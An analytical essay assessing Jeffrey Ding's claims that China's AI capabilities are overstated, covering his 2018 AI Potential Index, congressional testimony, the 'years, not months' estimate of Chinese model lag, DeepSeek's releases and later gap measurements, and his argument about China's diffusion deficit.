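# Jeffrey Ding's case that China's AI strength is overstated, and how it held up after DeepSeek

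## What Ding claimed in 2018 and 2019, and how he measured it

Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University who writes ChinAI, a newsletter of translated Chinese writing on artificial intelligence. Since 2018 he has argued that people outside China overrate the country's AI capabilities. He began making the case as a doctoral student at Oxford, where he led research on China at the Centre for the Governance of AI, part of the university's Future of Humanity Institute. He set out the first version of his argument in a March 2018 report, which contains a numerical index of national AI strength, and in testimony to a congressional commission in June 2019.

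*Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) was a response to the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. Ding reported that the plan aimed for China to be level with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some fields by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also called for the core AI industry to produce more than 150 billion yuan ($22.5 billion) a year by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. One market research firm expected output of about 15 billion yuan in 2017, so the 2020 target meant tenfold growth in three years.

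Several prominent people expected China to lead the world in AI. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, warned in 2017 that China would catch up with the United States by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had run Google's Chinese business, defended this view most fully in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. Lee thought that the hard research was mostly over. He saw deep learning, the family of methods behind most recent progress, as the one big breakthrough, and thought the remaining work of building businesses on it suited China's entrepreneurs and its many competent engineers. He also thought that, given enough computing power and engineering skill, the amount of data determines how good an algorithm is, and that China had more data than anyone.

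Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding disputed both steps in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a review of Lee's book for *Foreign Affairs* in November 2018. They argued that deep learning had advanced through a long series of small and medium-sized innovations, which were still arriving, so laboratories that did fundamental research would keep an advantage. They also argued that a data set is mostly useful for problems closely related to it. Records of what Chinese readers click on help predict their future clicks, but it is hard to see how they would help an air force.

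The rival view gained ground only afterwards. In the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, Schmidt and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in commercial and national security uses of AI, on course to overtake the United States within a decade. Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Its members told Congress in 2021 that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to take the lead within ten years if trends held, according to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021). The NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* described China as an AI peer in many areas and the leader in some applications.

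### The AI Potential Index

Ding tested the claim that China was winning by measuring four drivers of AI development: hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial AI sector. He chose measurable proxies for each driver and expressed them as shares of the world total. He averaged the proxies within each driver, then averaged the four drivers with equal weight to produce the AI Potential Index, which estimates a country's share of the world's AI capability. A score of 100 would mean that one country had complete control of the technology.

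| Driver | Proxy, as a share of the world total | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production (2015) | 4% | 50% |
| | Financing of FPGA chipmakers (2017) | 7.6% | 42.4% |
| | *Average* | *5.8* | *46.2* |
| Data | Mobile users (2016) | *20.0* | *5.5* |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts | 13.1% | 26.2% |
| | Presentations at the AAAI conference (2015) | 20.5% | 48.4% |
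| | *Average* | *16.8* | *37.3* |
| Commercial sector | AI companies (2017) | 23% | 42% |
| | Investment in AI companies (2012–2016) | 6.6% | 43.4% |
| | Equity funding of AI startups (2017) | 48% | 38% |
| | *Average* | *25.9* | *41.1* |

(FPGAs are chips that a user can reconfigure after manufacture. AAAI is the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which runs one of the field's main conferences.)

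The final step is simple arithmetic:

China: (5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9) / 4 = 17

United States: (46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1) / 4 = 33

Ding therefore stated that China's AI capabilities were about half of America's. The press changed the meaning slightly. Axios' *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* (2018) also quoted Ding's remark that some of the rhetoric about Chinese advances was "overblown". But "half as good" suggests a comparison of quality, and none of the eight proxies measures how well any AI system performs. They mostly count inputs (chips, phones, people, firms and money). A country with far less of these could still build equally good systems if it concentrated what it had.

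Ding knew that equal weights were a guess. Experts disagreed widely about how much each driver mattered, and Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, held that data was the ultimate driver and would make up for China's deficits elsewhere. So Ding worked out how much more data would have to matter before China drew level. He multiplied each country's data score by a factor x, divided the other three scores by x, and set the totals equal:

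20x + (5.8 + 16.8 + 25.9)/x = 5.5x + (46.2 + 37.3 + 41.1)/x

This reduces to 14.5x² = 76.1, which gives x ≈ 2.29. Since data's weight is multiplied by x while every other driver's weight is divided by x, the weight of data relative to any other driver is x², or about 5.2. Ding wrote "over four times", apparently because he rounded each factor down to 2 before multiplying. His statement is true but understates his result. At the break-even point, data makes up nearly two thirds of the index's total weight.

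Lu and Lee might well have accepted a weight of two thirds, so this doesn't refute them. But it shows how extreme a view of data they needed to reach parity from these figures, which is useful because people had argued mostly in slogans about data and oil.

The commercial driver is less robust. Ding averaged a count of companies, investment from 2012 to 2016, and startup funding in 2017. China had 6.6% of the investment but 48% of the startup funding. A different calculation from the same table, which is not Ding's, keeps only the 2017 startup funding as the commercial proxy. China then scores about 23 and the United States about 32, so China still trails, but at roughly 70% of the American level rather than half. One year of venture funding is a poor measure on its own, and Ding warned that speculative over-investment could produce a boom and a bust. The older investment figures were also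 in dispute. Ding reported a rival estimate, from the Chinese data firm IT Juzi and Tencent's research institute, that gave China 33% of world AI funding and the United States 51%.

The other proxies have problems too. Ding used mobile users as a proxy for data because he had forecasts of China's share of world data but could find no comparable American figure. The World Bank series he used counts subscriptions, so the United States has 416.7 million "users", more than its population. The percentages for China and the United States also imply different world totals, about 7.0 billion and 7.6 billion respectively, though correcting this would move the index by less than half a point. A more serious problem is that the number of phone subscriptions is weak evidence of how useful the data is. The *Foreign Affairs* review mentioned that Tencent, which owns the app WeChat and so has one of the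 largest collections of such data, had trouble combining data from its own departments.

Ding used two measures of hardware. The first was each country's share of all semiconductor production, which includes chips for every sort of device. Graphics processors (GPUs) mattered most for training AI, and his text is more informative about them than his index. Four of the ten leading American chipmakers specialised in GPUs, and none of the ten leading Chinese ones did. The second measure was funding for makers of FPGAs, chips that can be reconfigured after manufacture, which came to $192.5 million in the United States and $34.4 million in China. It covered only two companies in each country, so one large investment could have changed it considerably. The hardware gap was probably real and possibly wider than the index shows, but these measures are too indirect to establish its size.

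This kind of average also treats the drivers as substitutes. A country with all the world's data and no chips would score 25, ahead of China's 17, though it could not train a model. Ding noted that the drivers depend on one another (better hardware improves algorithms, and better algorithms make more use of hardware), but a simple mean does not reflect that.

Ding conceded most of this in advance. He called the index a "first-cut" estimate and a rough guess, said that the relative sizes mattered more than the specific numbers, and expected the method to need refining. He had kept only measures for which he could find reliable figures for both countries. As a rough estimate, the index supports the conclusion that the United States had a good deal more than China of most of the ingredients anyone could count around 2017, but it gives little support to any exact ratio between the two.

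### The testimony of June 2019

A year later Ding appeared before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, and left out the index. His written statement for the commission's *Hearing on Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019) opens with what he called the "AI abstraction problem". He argued that people use "AI" for anything from a branch of mathematics to a swarm of drones, which makes the term too vague to support a comparison between countries. His best example was a House subcommittee's 2018 warning that China's growing investment in AI threatened American leadership. The only evidence the subcommittee cited was China's spending on all research and development.

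Ding instead made narrower comparisons of scientific inputs and outputs, the layers of the industry from basic software to finished products, and separate fields such as computer vision and language processing. Much of his evidence showed that China was stronger in quantity than in quality. China led the world in the number of AI papers and first patent filings, but its AI papers from 2016 drew 15% fewer citations than the world average, while American ones drew 83% more. Inventors who first filed an AI patent application in China later filed it in another country only 4% of the time, compared with 32% for the United States and 40% for Japan. Ding also cited an econometric study that found Chinese subsidies had inflated patent counts by more than a fifth.

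He divided the talent figures in a similar way, separating AI practitioners, who can apply existing software packages to a problem, from experts, who drive fundamental research. China came second in the world for practitioners, with 39,200 to America's 78,700 by Tencent's count. By the Canadian company Element AI's count, China had 2% of the world's experts and the United States had 41%. Ding did not remark that he had entered the same Tencent figures under "AI experts" in his 2018 index. By his later definitions, he had been counting practitioners, and a count of experts would have lowered China's score.

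For the foundations of the industry, Ding relied most on a figure about open-source AI software, the freely available tools developers use to build their systems. The main developers of 66% of this software were based in the United States, compared with 13% in China. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a fellow witness, explained that researchers all over the world worked on TensorFlow and PyTorch, which came from Google and Facebook, and that this gave the two companies a strength rivals could not simply copy.

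One of the commissioners, Roy Kamphausen, asked whether this argument might be slanted in favor of the American side. Ding answered that the software figures came from a Chinese government white paper, and that Chinese analysts tended to play down their country's advantages. This reply is fair but not quite complete, because officials and companies who want more support for a sector have reason to stress how far behind it is.

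Parts of the testimony are weaker. Ding argued that raw patent counts mislead, but he relied on them for military AI, where American filings from 2003 to 2015 outnumbered Chinese ones by about seven to one. He admitted at the hearing that patents were an imperfect guide to weapons, many of which are not patented publicly. He also deferred to another witness, Elsa Kania, on the Chinese military, whose research is more opaque than America's. Filing abroad is an uncertain sign of quality too, because a firm that sells only in China has little reason to pay for a patent in Europe.

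The larger weakness is that nearly all of these figures describe China's position at a single time, while the people Ding was answering were mostly talking about trends. Ding's own 2018 report shows China's share of presentations at the AAAI conference rising from 12% in 2010 to 20.5% in 2015, and its share of AI startup funding rising from 11.3% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. Allison and Schmidt drew on a projection by the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research organisation in Seattle, that China would pass the United States in the most-cited half of AI papers in 2019 and in the top 1% by 2025. None of the numbers Ding gave the commission contradicts that projection.

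Past cases didn't show whether Americans were more likely to overestimate or underestimate a rival. Ding cited Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, as a case in which Americans may have overestimated a rival's technology. Near the end of the panel, Commissioner Jeffrey Fiedler, making a separate point, said Washington had been wrong about how quickly China could modernise its military.

### Snapshots, forecasts and open questions

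How much later events can tell us about Ding's claims depends on the kind of claim. His estimate that China had about half of American AI capability described the years 2012 to 2017, so nothing a Chinese company released in 2025 can refute it. A critic would have to show that the proxies misrepresented those years, which is not difficult for the exact ratio. The figures on citations, experts and open-source software also describe a fixed period, but they are more reliable because each measures something narrower.

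Ding did make a forecast about hardware. Chinese factories met less than 13% of the country's demand for integrated circuits, and he concluded that catching up in AI hardware might take a long time, "if it happens at all". His statement to the commission that China was "not poised to overtake" the United States could be read as either a description or a forecast. It is in the present tense and rests on figures from the time, but listeners would have taken it as a prediction, especially since Ding told the commissioners that he was sanguine about the American lead. He put no date on either claim, so both are harder to assess than Schmidt's claims, which included specific years.

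In 2018 Ding wrote that Chinese researchers could quickly replicate the most advanced algorithms from anywhere in the world, but that they tended to work on applications of existing technology. He thought a critical question for the country's future research was whether they would adopt the "moonshot" mindset that leads to new kinds of AI. He left the answer open, and this is the main question that DeepSeek's 2025 releases bear on.

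Kamphausen's question required Ding to argue against himself, and he raised two more possibilities. A shift to chips customised for AI might give newcomers an opening, as earlier shifts in chip technology had done. Analysts might also be paying too much attention to invention, because the United States could remain the leading innovator while China put the innovations to use faster. Ding doubted this second possibility at the time, and a few years later he argued in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that China was weak at spreading AI through the economy.

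## DeepSeek and the claim that Chinese models trail by years

On 2 June 2023, *Foreign Affairs* published *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, in which Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Ding wrote that China "trails years, not months" behind its competitors in large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. This was a claim about the AI systems themselves, whereas Ding's 2018 comparison of countries had looked at what went into AI. Toner had testified alongside Ding in 2019, and Xiao worked in political science at Columbia University.

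They were responding to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who had warned the Senate in May that regulation could slow American industry so much that China or somebody else moved faster. The three authors argued that the United States was far enough ahead to regulate its AI companies safely. That September, Ding repeated the sentence about years to the Senate Intelligence Committee. In his written testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), he also forecast that the American lead in AI capabilities "should endure", but didn't say for how long or how large it would be.

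The estimate of years came from conversations in which Chinese researchers told Toner, Xiao and Ding that their country's models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. The article supported this with examples of hype, such as WuDao 2.0, released in 2021. The press admired it for having ten times as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it was a collection of separate models, which inflated the count.

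Ding and Xiao had published a milder judgement two months earlier, in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (2023). They studied 26 Chinese models from 2020 to 2022 and thought the best of them "not far behind" the West. They wrote that Chinese developers had released larger models than GPT-3 within a year of its announcement in May 2020, naming Huawei's PanGu-α and Inspur's Yuan 1.0. PanGu-α did appear within the year, but Huawei stopped training it early, after using about a fifth of the computation that went into GPT-3. Yuan 1.0 used slightly more computation than GPT-3, but their table dates it to October 2021, so 17 months is the better estimate of how long a Chinese company took to train a model at that scale.

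Ding gave a similar figure in a June 2023 interview, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, where he said Chinese models took one and a half to two years to match GPT-3's performance. This is the closest thing to a measurement behind "years, not months", but GPT-3 was already three years old. The frontier model was by then GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, after the period the 26 models covered.

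Ding and his co-authors expected the gap to last for several reasons. Chinese laboratories relied on foreigners to open up new directions. Censorship made it risky to release a chatbot that might discuss any topic, and one Chinese chief executive joked that the country's models weren't allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine recall the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Chips were another constraint, since 17 of the Chinese models used chips from the American company Nvidia and only three used Chinese ones. In his Senate testimony, Ding added a shortage of good Chinese-language training data. In the interview he also mentioned commercial pressure. He thought OpenAI was free to experiment, while researchers at Alibaba and Tencent had revenue targets to meet.

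### V3, R1 and the reaction

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in July 2023, a month after the *Foreign Affairs* article appeared. The company released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download their trained parameters and run them.

V3 is a "mixture of experts" model. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them to produce each word or piece of a word, which saves a lot of computation. R1 is V3 with further training in reasoning. The Center for AI Safety described this training as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model with o1.

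Observers disagreed slightly about how good R1 was. Charles Mok of Stanford, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, considered R1 on par with OpenAI's o1, and V3 on par with GPT-4o. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* called R1's reasoning "somewhat comparable" to o1's. It also noted that DeepSeek reportedly had only 100 to 150 engineers. R1 came out a little over four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and under seven weeks after the full version.

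Much of the excitement was about cost. DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost about $5.6 million, based on some 2.8 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour. That figure covers the final training run but not research, equipment and salaries, as Foreign Policy pointed out. It also excludes the later training that turned V3 into R1. Comparing $5.6 million with the whole budget of an American laboratory was therefore meaningless, though V3 was still cheap to train.

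On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, erasing $589 billion in market value. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" and President Trump called it a wake-up call. According to CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Toner works, Nvidia's share price mostly recovered within weeks. The fall reflected investors' fears about demand for chips and is weak evidence of how far apart the two countries were.

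Andreessen's phrase is awkward for Ding because the *Foreign Affairs* article warned only against overestimating a rival, citing the imaginary "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War. But the phrase also reflects well on him, because he had warned in a 2022 working paper that underestimating China could bring a "Sputnik-like shock".

### How far behind

The longest comparison of the two countries comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many test results into one index of capability. Between 2023 and about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

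On this evidence, "years, not months" was an exaggeration, even for 2023. CSET credited V3 with GPT-4-level performance, and V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4. Although that is nearly two years, it is only a rough upper limit on the gap, because an earlier Chinese model may have reached the same level and Mok ranked V3 with a later and better OpenAI model. Ding's forecast that the American lead should last has held up much better than his description of its size.

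Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the most up-to-date figures for the period since R1. It measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days between the first day a publicly available proprietary model reached its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index and the day its weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Country | Weights released | Lag at release |
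|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | US | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | China | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | China | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | US | December 2026 | 175 days |

These are the most favourable figures one can take, because a lag is at its shortest on the day of release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Nothing had happened to the model; 29 days had passed without a better open-weight one. An average over the calendar therefore comes out longer, and Epoch AI found an average open-weight lag of four months since January 2026. (Both measures cover open-weight models from any country, but by 2026 the leading ones were Chinese.)

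The choice of test matters at least as much. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses another Artificial Analysis index, which matches V3 to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and so puts it 9.8 months behind. Mok's comparison with GPT-4o would put it about seven months behind. *Uncomfortably close* describes a coding test run by the programmer Paul Gauthier, in which V3 beat every model except o1, so it was at most a few months behind. All three results can be right, because a model may be strong at coding and weaker elsewhere.

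Some tests also overstate the ability of models whose developers have seen the questions. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on public ones, but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions nobody can download. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure probably deserves more weight than it usually gets. The two analyses also show different trends. On the 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around R1, while on the Artificial Analysis index it shrank to 2.2 months with DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026.

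Moonshot claimed that Kimi K3 performed about as well as the best American models. Chris McGuire said in a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) discussion that a joint US and UK government assessment had concluded the model was closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. That is about twice the lag Raschka calculated for the same model.

None of these methods can account for models that American companies haven't released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models. There was reason to suspect this with o1, because reports of a reasoning project inside OpenAI had circulated since late 2023. DeepSeek published R1 quickly, so the four months between the releases of o1 and R1 probably understate how far behind its researchers were.

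A month also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of task, in human working time, that they can complete in half of attempts. Mozilla estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, whose task length was doubling every 5.5 months. At that rate, the best closed models could complete tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If progress were twice as fast, the same 4.4-month lag would mean tasks about three times as long. So although the lag is shorter than in 2021, the difference in ability may have shrunk much less.

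Most other estimates fall within the same range, and nobody measuring the gap since R1 has found it to be anywhere near two years. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* put Chinese models three to six months behind in May 2025. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, the analyst Kyle Chan said they were behind by "several months or more". At the low end, Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap has narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three.

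### What happened to the reasons

The evidence that China lags in chips has held up better than the conclusion that its models trail by years. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the October 2022 US export controls on advanced chips sold to China. Washington tightened the rules a year later, too late to stop DeepSeek. Chinese chip manufacturing was still struggling. In March 2025 *Fortune* reported a think tank's estimate that only about 20% of the advanced chips made by SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, were usable, though the *Financial Times* had put the yield for Huawei's AI chips at 40%. American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10%, according to an estimate in *Foreign Affairs*.

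Spending is just as uneven. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, and Chan compared this with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. So on hardware and money, the broad picture in Ding's 2018 index would be much the same today. DeepSeek undermined the inference that fewer inputs lead to much worse models. A country's total chips and spending matter less when one company with 150 engineers and enough chips for a single good training run can get within months of the frontier.

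Speech controls did delay Chinese models. MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* attributes China's late start to regulation, with the first eight approved models reaching the public only in August 2023. But the approved list later grew to 117, and censorship didn't stop DeepSeek's app from reaching the top of Apple's download chart. Ding had expected companies to avoid the problem by building products for businesses. He didn't anticipate that open weights would let foreigners remove the restrictions, as the American company Perplexity did when it retrained a version of R1.

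The argument from Chinese-language data was always the weakest, because Chinese developers could train on English text too. Ding and Xiao's own report describes a Baidu model whose English version set a record on an English test, and a Chinese research institute's data set with 300 gigabytes of English text.

DeepSeek's staff are harder to fit into Ding's earlier argument. In 2019 he cited a count that gave China 2% of the world's AI experts, but ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* attributes DeepSeek's success to engineers trained in China and unconditional funding from High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns it. The company preferred recruits with no more than five years' experience. The funding supports Ding's explanation, because it gave DeepSeek the freedom he thought Chinese laboratories lacked. DeepSeek looked less like a lucky exception after Moonshot, which had less capital, released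 Kimi K2 in July 2025, and Z.ai, Alibaba and MiniMax followed with strong models too.

### Dependence and distillation

The evidence remains most divided on one of Ding's reasons, China's reliance on foreign breakthroughs. In June 2023 Ding said he had seen no Chinese paper using reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that turned GPT-3 into something like ChatGPT, and he suspected it needed know-how outsiders couldn't get from reading. Nineteen months later DeepSeek used a different form of reinforcement learning to build R1. OpenAI hadn't published its method for o1, so DeepSeek had to do more than reproduce a paper, and it then published its own method.

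Still, o1 came first and showed that the approach was worth the money. Ding had described the same pattern with GPT-3, when Chinese companies invested after someone else had shown that the approach worked. R1 resolves half of the question he left open in 2018 by showing that a Chinese laboratory could do difficult, original engineering very fast. It doesn't show that one could open a new direction for the field.

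American officials think the dependence goes further, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In February 2026, American companies accused Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale. In April, a White House memorandum described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" conducted mainly from China, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it*. The White House later made the same charge about Kimi K3, and added that Moonshot had trained it on banned American chips in Thailand.

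If these accusations are true, they support the 2023 argument more than they weaken it. A laboratory that learns from a rival's model needs the rival to build it first, so it is still in the rival's slipstream, though only months behind. The accusations don't establish how much of a model's ability came from copying, which could be anything from a little to most of it. DeepSeek couldn't have copied o1's full reasoning directly for R1, because OpenAI showed users only summaries of it.

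Ding doubts that Chinese laboratories depend on distillation. In May 2026 he devoted an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, to a policy paper by Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, and listed this dependence among the paper's unfounded assumptions. His support for this is thin. In a footnote, he links to an article about how Anthropic's broad language could harm American developers, and remarks that a company that had paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating books was poorly placed to complain. Neither point bears on whether the Chinese laboratories depend on distillation.

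### Open-weight models

China's position in open-source AI has reversed. In his 2019 testimony, Ding stressed America's dominance of open-source software, and as late as June 2023 he said that open-source techniques weren't available to Chinese companies.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, included a timeline of key releases in an October 2026 lecture, *Open Language Models*. All four entries for 2023 came from Meta or the French company Mistral. Of the ten from January 2025 to August 2026, nine were Chinese and one came from OpenAI. Use has also shifted toward Chinese models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, making them the largest family there. On Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model in December 2026 was about three months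 behind the best Chinese one.

This doesn't overturn the 2019 evidence, which was mostly about the tools for building AI. PyTorch and TensorFlow are American in origin, and in a 2021 survey that Ding cited, only about 3% of computer vision researchers and students in China said they would use domestic alternatives. But it shows that an American lead in one layer of open software gave little protection in the next layer.

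### Ding after DeepSeek

Ding has followed DeepSeek closely in his newsletter. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, he called the company a "road builder" in the title of an issue.

One article Ding featured there was titled "Don't Overestimate Nvidia; Don't Underestimate DeepSeek". Soon afterwards, he asked in another issue's title what CANN, the software that developers use to program Huawei's AI chips, could do for China's independent computing capacity.

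Ding stated his later view most fully in the May 2026 issue on Anthropic. He neither defended "years, not months" nor offered a new estimate. He argued that separate American and Chinese AI systems hardly exist, since Perplexity's subscribers could use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. He also repeated his January 2025 objection to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expected AI to surpass almost all humans within a year or two. Ding wrote that if the effects on national power take a decade or more, export controls look less attractive because they give China time and reason to build its own advanced chip industry.

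Ding also objected to Anthropic's assumption that if Chinese models came close to American ones, China would win at putting them to use. He thought his own research had already proved the company wrong on this.

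## The argument that China adopts technology more slowly than it invents it

In research dating back to 2022, Ding separates two abilities that most comparisons of countries treat as one. Innovation capacity is a country's ability to produce technology that is new to the world. Diffusion capacity is its ability to spread and use new technology across its economy, wherever the technology came from. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), Ding argued that China is good at inventing technology but poor at adopting it, which he calls a diffusion deficit, and that this leaves it far from being a science and technology superpower.

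Ding accepts that the ability to invent technology and the ability to adopt it usually go together. A country that invents a method has a head start in using it, and outsiders often lack the unwritten know-how. But schooling, openness to trade and the rules for turning university research into businesses also affect how fast a technology spreads, so a country can be good at inventing and bad at adopting, or the reverse.

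Ding told The Wire China that a general-purpose technology keeps improving, has a wide variety of uses, and has its full effect only when other technologies change along with it. The last trait makes adoption slow. For example, an electric motor did little for a factory laid out around a steam engine until the owner rearranged the machines. Ding concludes that the country that makes such adjustments across the most industries gains the most economically, whether or not it invented the technology.

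In his February 2023 testimony, *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, Ding cited two economic studies in support. One estimated that 93% of productivity growth in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. The other, by Michelle Alexopoulos, found that measures of how widely information about new products was spreading tracked later productivity better than research spending and patenting did. Alexopoulos's finding is the better evidence, since the 93% figure shows that rich countries borrow most of the knowledge they use, but not that some grow faster because they are better at borrowing.

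If Ding is right, the usual measures overstate the strength of a country like China, because patents, papers and research budgets all measure invention rather than adoption. Using indicators of innovation and advanced industry, ITIF (2023), a Washington think tank, put China's capabilities in 2020 at about 75% of America's in proportion to size, and 139% in absolute terms. In an interview with Costigan, *U.S. May Be Overstating China's Technological Prowess*, Ding mentioned an Australian institute's finding that China led in 37 of 44 technologies, and doubted that the finding was right even for innovation.

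DeepSeek's models don't refute this argument, because a country that can build R1 but can't spread it through its economy has a larger diffusion deficit than one that can do neither. Ding was still making the case two months after R1 came out, on the CSIS podcast *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2025), where he said that leadership should depend on the spread of a technology rather than the next breakthrough. Only evidence about adoption, or eventually about growth, can count against the argument.

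### Two historical cases

Ding's first case is the United States between 1860 and 1890, when measures of invention would have underrated the country because they missed how well it adopted technology. Germany led in chemistry, and ambitious Americans went there to study. But American industry was better at applying chemical engineering across many kinds of production, and the United States went on to become the leading economic power.

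The Soviet Union after 1950 is the opposite case. It launched the first satellite, trained about twice as many science PhDs as the United States, and by 1970 spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country. But its factories were slow to adopt new methods. Soviet steelworks were among the first to use continuous casting, in which molten steel goes straight into slabs instead of cooling in separate moulds, but in 1980 the method accounted for only 10.7% of Soviet steel, compared with 59% in Japan. By then Soviet productivity growth had slowed badly.

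Ding's essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), quotes a 1969 CIA assessment that the technology in general use in every major Soviet industry was behind the West's. This supports Ding's argument because it shows that an analyst could have seen the Soviet deficit at the time. It also means that American assessments were less uniformly mistaken than he suggests.

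The Soviet case is only a rough guide to China, though. Central planning gave Soviet managers little reason to adopt new technology, and it can explain both the poor adoption and the slowdown. Chinese companies mostly face competitors. Ding would reply that planning still has some effect in China. He told Costigan that government institutes still do much of the country's research, which hinders cooperation between universities and companies. He also testified that in 2018 China spent a smaller share of its GDP on public education than Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico or South Africa, though it spent far more than any of them on research.

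Japan excelled at adopting continuous casting in steelmaking, but Ding argues in his later book that it failed to overtake the United States because it spread computers too narrowly. Slow adoption in one industry, such as steel, is weak evidence of how well a country will adopt a general-purpose technology, because continuous casting serves only that industry while computers serve nearly all of them.

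### The test on the Global Innovation Index

To measure the gap between China's ability to invent technology and its ability to adopt it, Ding used the 2020 Global Innovation Index, in which the World Intellectual Property Organization ranks countries on dozens of indicators. He sorted some of these indicators into two groups. The innovation group includes the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three companies. The diffusion group includes the strength of links between businesses and universities. He averaged each country's world ranks on the indicators in each group, so a lower number is better.

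| | Average rank, innovation | Average rank, diffusion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |
| China behind the US by | 1.9 | 20.3 | 18.4 |

Ding gives the averages but not the differences between them. China nearly matches the United States on innovation but ranks about 20 places behind it on diffusion. This is a notable change from his 2018 index, which put China's AI capability at about half of America's. The two indexes measure different things, but the newer argument depends on China being a strong innovator, because otherwise there would be no diffusion deficit.

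The last column shows that the United States, by the same method, has a deficit of 15 places, nearly half the size of China's, and nobody takes that as a sign that American growth will falter. A fair measure of the deficit peculiar to China is therefore closer to 18 places than 33, which is still substantial.

Ranks are also a crude measure because they don't show how far apart countries are. If many countries have similar scores, a tiny difference in performance can move a country 20 places, while a leader far ahead of the runner-up still ranks only one place higher. An average of ranks hides these gaps, and one very bad result can dominate it. In a group of ten indicators, falling from 20th to 120th on one worsens the average rank by ten places.

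Sorting the indicators into measures of innovation and measures of diffusion also takes judgement. Links between businesses and universities help both to produce inventions and to spread them. Companies do research partly to understand and copy other people's work, which would make research spending a sign of diffusion as well.

China's size raises a further doubt, which Ding's reviewers don't mention. A country of 1.4 billion people needs only three excellent universities and three big-spending companies to do well on the innovation indicators described above, while measures of how far technology has spread tend to cover the whole economy, including poor provinces and small firms. A large middle-income country will therefore tend to look better at inventing than at adopting, even if it adopts quickly for its level of income. The test can show that China's adoption trails its best laboratories,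 but not how much of that gap comes from weak institutions and how much from the fact that much of the country is still fairly poor.

Ding also ran the calculation on the 2014 and 2017 editions. This helps rule out a result caused by one unusual year, but not one caused by the sorting or the use of ranks, which carry over from one edition to the next.

Ding's other evidence was mostly about how slowly Chinese businesses took up digital tools. He regarded high-speed rail and mobile payments as exceptions. Some of the evidence was old. An index in a 2017 report ranked China 83rd in access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States, and Ding was still citing that ranking in the present tense in September 2024.

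### The limits Ding set

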